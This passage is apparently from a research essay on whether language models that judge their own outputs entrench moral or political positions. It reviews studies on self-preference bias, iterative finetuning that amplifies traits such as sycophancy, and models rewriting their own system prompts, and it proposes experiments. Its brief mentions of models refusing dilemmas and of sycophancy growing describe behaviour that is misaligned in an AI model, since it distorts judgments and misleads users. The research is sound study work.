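The study should also report each model's results separately. In the study of requests, 29 of the 60 made Opus 5 more likely to comply and Gemini 3.1 Pro less likely. Opposite effects like these can cancel out in an average, as could happen if some judges favour their own position and others mark it down.

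### How the study could go wrong

Four problems could distort the results even if the tester follows every step.

| Problem | Effect on the results | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Models refuse to write or grade some essays | The position effect is probably too small | More essays or scores are missing on one side |
| Scores bunch at the top of the scale | Position and style effects both shrink | Many scores of 6 or 7, and frequent ties |
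| An essay softens the position in its outline | The position effect shrinks in that writer's style | Readers find more uncommitted essays, and the position effect differs between styles |
| Training changes more than the twins' positions | The part that follows the judge's own position may be too large or too small | The twins score essays on unrelated subjects differently |

Refusals are likely to be most common where a model's position is strongest. Huang had to analyse two of the 20 dilemmas separately because some companies' models refused to answer them. If a model will not argue for a position it firmly rejects, dropping that dilemma removes a case where it might have shown a strong preference as a judge. Giving the missing essay the lowest score would exaggerate that preference.

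When models write the essays, there is a real risk that they will soften the positions they are asked to defend. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who relied heavily on a model than among those who wrote without one. In the invented example, the judge might give the other models' essays for keeping the promise 4.7 instead of 4.4 because they were less firm. The position effect would then fall from 0.9 to (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75, and the style effect from 0.3 to 0.15.

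Scores that bunch near the top of the scale can distort the measured effects more. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found this bunching in judges' scores. On a five-point scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave the better of two answers a higher score in only 50.1% of pairs. Suppose a second judge has the same preferences as the one in the example but is 1.8 points more lenient. Its four scores would be 7.4, 7.1, 6.5 and 6.2, but the scale stops at 7, so it gives 7, 7, 6.5 and 6.2. The cap alone reduces the position effect to 0.65 and the style effect to 0.15.

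Judges can differ widely in leniency. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 12 models scored essays from a Brazilian exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and their averages ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 points below. A lenient judge could therefore seem less biased than a strict one only because its scores had reached the top of the scale. Pairwise choices have no such ceiling, so if a judge's preference is weak in its scores but strong in its choices, the tester should suspect that the scale is hiding part of the preference.

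## How to tell whether self-judging entrenches a position

A judge that overrates essays for its own position entrenches that position only if its scores influence what the model says later, for example through training. If a company uses the scores only to compare finished models, the bias distorts the ranking but does not change the models.

Entrenchment also means that the position grew stronger because the model already held it, and that it outlasts its original cause. A model that goes from recommending help for the stranger 60% of the time to 90% may only be approaching an answer it would have reached from any starting point. To show that the earlier position mattered, a tester has to compare the model with a copy that started from the opposite position.

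### A simple model of repeated selection

Suppose a developer asks a model many times what the man should do. A share p of the answers recommend helping the stranger (position A), and the rest recommend keeping the promise (position B). The developer pairs the answers at random, and a judge picks a winner in each pair. The next version of the model learns to give the two positions in the same proportions as the winners. When paired answers disagree, A wins with probability q.

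In a share p² of the pairs both answers take position A, so A wins whatever the judge prefers. In a share 2p(1 − p) the answers disagree, and A wins a fraction q of these. The new share is therefore:

New p = p² + 2p(1 − p)q

Subtracting p gives the change in one round:

Change in p = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

This is the two-candidate case of a formula that Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) derive in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

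Now suppose the judge has a fixed lean towards helping, with q = 0.52. A model that starts at p = 0.6 rises by 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.0096. A model that starts at p = 0.4 rises by the same amount, since 0.4 × 0.6 is the same product. Suppose instead that the judge's preference follows the model's current position:

q = 0.5 + 0.2(p − 0.5)

At p = 0.6, q is again 0.52 and the share rises by 0.0096, while at p = 0.4, q is 0.48 and the share falls by the same amount. The table shows what happens if the process continues.

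| Judge's preference | Start | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lean | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Fixed lean | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Follows the model | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Follows the model | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Under the fixed lean, both models move toward the same answer, and the one that began at 0.40 is only about 20 rounds behind. But when the judge's preference follows the model, the starting position determines which answer the model moves toward. A single round from p = 0.6 would look the same in both cases, so testing one starting position is not enough to distinguish them.

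A real judge might have both a lean that most models share and a preference that depends on its own position. If q = 0.52 + 0.2(p − 0.5), the tipping point moves from 0.5 down to 0.4. Models that started at 0.45 and 0.6 would both move towards helping, and a tester could miss the preference that depends on each model's own position. The starting positions therefore need to be far apart.

### What the theory adds

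Ferbach and colleagues proved that repeatedly selecting outputs under a fixed preference, without outside data, drives a model towards the highest-scoring outputs it could produce at the start. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead let the selector's preference drift towards whatever the model produces. Their selectors are human users, but a model that judges itself is a natural extreme case. They proved that any output can take over completely if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and the selector's preference.

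Their main experiment used an image generator trained on ten kinds of picture. When the selector initially preferred aeroplanes, their share rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When it initially preferred cats, cats took over instead. This is weaker evidence of feedback than it looks, because the preference moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round. After 20 rounds, the original preference still made up about 82% of the current one (0.99²⁰). Two selectors with fixed but different tastes would have produced almost the same result.

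Adding outside data can stop the outcome from depending on where the model started. When 90% of each round's training images came from the original dataset, the aeroplane and cat runs both stayed close to an even mix. Under the simple model, much less should be enough if the judge's preference is weak. If 10% of the training answers in each round came from a balanced outside source, a model at 0.6 would move to 0.9 × 0.6096 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.599, and a model at 0.4 would move to 0.401. Both would drift back towards 0.5, even though the judge still favoured its own position.

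*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model whose reward for each answer is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that answer. It proves that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially over the rounds, which seems to be the opposite conclusion about starting points. But "poor" here means that the model gives low probability to its own most likely answer, whichever answer that is. The paper measures this as the average of 1 divided by that probability. A model that starts with a 0.6 probability of helping and one that starts at 0.4 both score 1/0.6 = 1.67, because each gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.6. Both scores approach 1 as the models become certain, the first of helping and the second of keeping the promise.

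With ideal training, each round of the method raises the odds between two answers to a power greater than 1. If the power were 1.1, one round would move the leading answer's share from 0.60 to 0.61 and the other's from 0.40 to 0.39. Repeated rounds would make the model nearly certain of the answer that led at the start. A developer who uses this reward on a question with no correct answer is therefore using a judge that favours whichever answer the model already preferred.

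### Training on moral arguments that the model judged itself

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues come closest to running such a loop on moral questions. The model they trained was the same small Gemma 4 judge that they checked against human ratings. They took dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic solver to check that the character in each could fulfil either of two duties but not both. Of 185 candidate dilemmas, 156 passed.

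The researchers combined each dilemma with five ethical frameworks: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. This produced 780 prompts, each of which told the model which framework to argue from. The training then worked as follows:

1. The model wrote eight answers to a prompt.
2. It compared every pair of answers for the quality of their arguments, in both orders, which took 56 comparisons.
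3. If swapping the order changed its choice, the pair counted as a tie.
4. The training made the winning answers more likely, with a penalty for answers longer than the others in the group.

The writer and the judge shared the same weights, so the judge changed as the training went on.

The researchers compared the model's answers on its first and second passes through the dilemmas to see how training had changed its writing. Its style had become more prescriptive. Words of necessity such as "must" and "should" increased by about one standard deviation, while connectives such as "because" and "though" became rarer. As a judge, the model had rewarded words of necessity more than any other feature the researchers measured, so it learned to write in the style it favoured.

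It did not adopt one ethical school. Of the style features, 86% changed in the same direction under all five frameworks. Even with a prompt for a Kantian argument, Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand.

The researchers then tested the model on questions from outside the training set:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that changed with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
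| Advice given indirectly | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with the narrator, whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

A model can become this consistent without judging itself, so the fall in reversals does not necessarily mean that its position has become firmer. With four chosen examples in its prompt, the untrained model changed only 2.1% of its verdicts when the order changed, and with four random examples it changed 4.3%. The trained model also accepted users' framing more often, which is evidence against a firmer hold on its own views. Its choices between arguments written by people depended more on their order than before, with reversals rising from 29.9% to 38.5%.

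The study cannot show whether self-judging entrenches a position. The researchers assigned the frameworks, so all eight answers to a prompt argued from the same one. The judge never chose between a Kantian answer and a utilitarian one, so selection could not directly make either more common. In the simple model, p = 1 within each group, so the change p(1 − p)(2q − 1) is zero whatever the judge prefers. Answers from the same framework could still recommend different actions, and counting those recommendations during training would show whether one side became more common.

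No run used a fixed outside judge either. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that the new register may therefore come from rewarding argument quality in general, whoever does the judging. They also trained each version only once, always starting from the same model.

Other researchers have compared a model's own judgments with those of outside judges, but they measured only task performance. *Grad2Reward* (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. The model did almost as well when it judged itself as when much larger models judged it, which gives developers a practical reason to let models judge themselves. A similar comparison on moral dilemmas would need to record which side the answers took as well as how good they were.

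### Which kinds of repeated training strengthen a trait

Even without a judge, a trait might grow when each version of a model is trained on text from the previous version. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a cynical view of human nature.

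GPT-4o mini scored the strength of each trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first model with the trait.

| Type of training | Starting point for each cycle | What happened to the traits |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers | Initial model | Mostly persisted or faded |
| Training on free-form documents | Initial model | Amplified in 12 of 270 runs |
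| DPO | Model from the previous cycle | Amplified under a wide range of settings |
| DPO | Initial model | Amplified in only one configuration, and stopped growing after the second cycle |

The few cases of amplification under supervised fine-tuning were hard to reproduce. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers began with 24 examples of the trait, but with 26 examples it had almost vanished by the sixth cycle. When they repeated the 24-example run ten times from the same first model, changing only the random seed, the trait never grew again. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten repeats. Models in which a trait grew often became less coherent too, and one ended up answering almost entirely in emojis.

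In the DPO runs, the preferred answer always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model, with no judge choosing between them. This was meant to represent users who consistently like newer models better. Each cycle therefore pushed the model further from its starting point, in whichever direction the trait had first shifted. A self-judging model would create the same pressure only if it kept preferring answers that expressed the trait more strongly.

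Tulu-3's agreement gap also grew during its DPO stage, but that was one round of training, not a repeated loop. The results of Roe and colleagues suggest that it matters whether developers continue from the previous model or restart from the initial one. Restarting mostly stopped the growth, although with enough training data, one trait still lasted for at least 20 cycles of supervised fine-tuning without becoming stronger.

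### Political bias over ten generations

The claim that political bias grows over training cycles goes back to *Bias Amplification* by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024). They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 American news articles split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The trained model then wrote a synthetic version of each article, and they trained the next generation on those versions. They repeated this for ten generations and used a separate classifier to label the political leaning of the output.

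Before any of this training, the classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning and 47.9% as centrist. The right-leaning share rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced articles and peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation. When the researchers kept 10% of the real articles in every round, the right-leaning share was 41.9% in the tenth generation.

A second series started from centrist articles alone, and the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten generations. 10% of the real articles stayed in the training data, but they were also centrist, so they could hardly have pulled the model in another direction.

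The two series moved towards different positions, but this is limited evidence that the starting position decides the outcome of self-judging, because no judge selected the articles and one series began from balanced data instead of an opposing position. Much of the growth in bias may come from how GPT-2 wrote the articles. Wang and colleagues had it choose the most probable next word every time. If GPT-2 gave one way of continuing a sentence a 60% probability and the alternative 40%, it would always write the first, and the next generation would never be trained on the alternative. The conference version, by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), also reports simulations in which bias grows even without sampling error, so random loss of rare views is not the only possible cause.

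When no real articles were mixed in, the text had become largely incoherent by the tenth generation, and it is unclear what a political label means for such text. The GPT-2 result shows that a political lean can grow in such a loop, but Roe and colleagues rarely found growth in newer models under comparable training, so we can't conclude that it usually does.

### Self-refinement without training

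An earlier study, *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), had six models judge their own work repeatedly without changing their weights. The models criticised and revised their own translations, short texts and mathematical solutions for up to ten rounds, keeping a revision only if they scored it higher than the previous version.

A graduate student scored samples of translations from Yoruba, taken from the beginning and end of the process. Scores ranged from −25 for the worst translation to 0 for a perfect one, and self-bias was the model's score minus the human score. GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 points to 14.6 and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, although the translations had not measurably improved.

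The gap between the model's score and the human score can grow even if the model becomes no more partial to its own work. Any noisy scorer will sometimes overrate a revision, and these mistakes accumulate when only higher-scoring revisions are kept. The study showed early on that repeated self-judging can raise scores without raising quality, but it did not involve moral or political positions, and nothing carried over to the model's next conversation.

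A model can also influence its later conversations by rewriting its own system prompt. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools to do this and let them test each new prompt before adopting it. Stated values such as honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in all six models and stayed stable, in one case through more than 100 revisions. However, all 54 runs began with an empty prompt, and the weights stayed the same throughout each run, so the models may have kept writing down values they already had, whatever the earlier prompts contained. Starting some runs with a prompt that favours one moral position and others with a prompt that favours its opposite would test whether the prompt itself makes a difference.

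### What a demonstration of entrenchment needs

A convincing demonstration would need five things:

1. **Opposite starting positions, assigned at random.** The tester makes copies of one model and trains them towards opposite answers, as in the twin-model test.
2. **Different ways of selecting the answers.** In one arm of the experiment the model judges its own answers, in another a fixed outside judge does so, and in a third the tester picks winners at random.
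3. **Several rounds.** A single round cannot show whether the copies are moving apart for good or heading for the same answer at different speeds.
4. **Questions outside the training set.** A model might learn a fixed response to the dilemmas it has seen without changing its view of similar ones.
5. **A test of whether the gap survives counterargument.** This checks whether the position lasts once the self-judging has stopped.

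The simple model shows why the different arms are needed. In this invented example, the copies start at 0.60 and 0.40 and go through ten rounds. The table adds a frozen copy of each starting model as a fourth kind of judge.

| Who picks the winners | Copy that started at 0.60 | Copy that started at 0.40 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, updated every round | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| A frozen copy of the starting model | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
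| An outside judge with a fixed lean | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Random choice | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Random choice leaves a gap of 0.20 because each version copies the last. Self-judging has an effect only if its gap is larger than 0.20. The frozen copies account for much of the extra gap. The rest appears because the updated judge becomes more one-sided along with the model.

In practice, the gap between the copies might grow even when answers are chosen at random rather than by a judge. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers that mixed the majority views of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in eleven different proportions. On questions covered by the training, the models became more one-sided than their data when they answered directly. If a 60/40 mix produces a model that favours one side more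 than 60% of the time, repeated training could widen the gap. Reasoning before answering reduced this effect, so a tester should keep the answer format the same in every arm.

Random variation can also hide the effect of selection. If the tester keeps 200 answers per round, the share taking position A will vary by about 3.5 percentage points (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 200) from sampling alone. The first round of selection in the example moves that share by less than one point. With 10,000 answers, the random variation falls to about half a point. Each arm also needs several complete runs, because Roe and colleagues saw growth disappear when they changed only the random seed.

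The tester should exclude balanced outside data from the main experiment, because even a small amount could cancel a weak effect. Another arm of the experiment could add it in realistic amounts. Developers rarely train a model on its own answers alone, so entrenchment that appeared only without outside data would matter less in practice.

Liu and colleagues also offer a way to test questions left out of training. They divided their survey questions into two sets and trained on only one. Preferences carried over to the untrained set, but more weakly, and hardly increased once one group supplied more than about 70% of the training answers. In the example of the promise and the stranger, the untrained set could include other conflicts between a promise and someone's need.

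A tester can check whether a position lasts by stopping the self-judging and trying to reverse its effects, for example with further training on balanced answers. A position that survives one kind of retraining may disappear under another. For Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and colleagues found that a second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mix removed a political preference however strong it had been, while DPO on balanced data left most of it in place.

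Researchers can test the position with counterarguments, without changing the weights. They should give each copy equally strong arguments for the side it now rejects, in a new conversation without its earlier answers. If those answers were included, a copy might stick to its position because it had already stated it, which would make the position look more durable than it is.

The tester also needs a comparison model that reached the same share by another route, such as training on answers that people selected. Two models that give the same answers can differ in how easily those answers change. Liu and colleagues told models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. Among models that favoured Democratic answers after two stages of training, those that had been neutral after the first stage switched in 39% of cases, while those that had favoured Democratic answers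 from the start switched in 14%. None of these models had judged itself, so a model's training history can make a position harder to change even without self-judging. The self-judged copy would have to resist change more than the comparison model before a tester could attribute the difference to self-judging.
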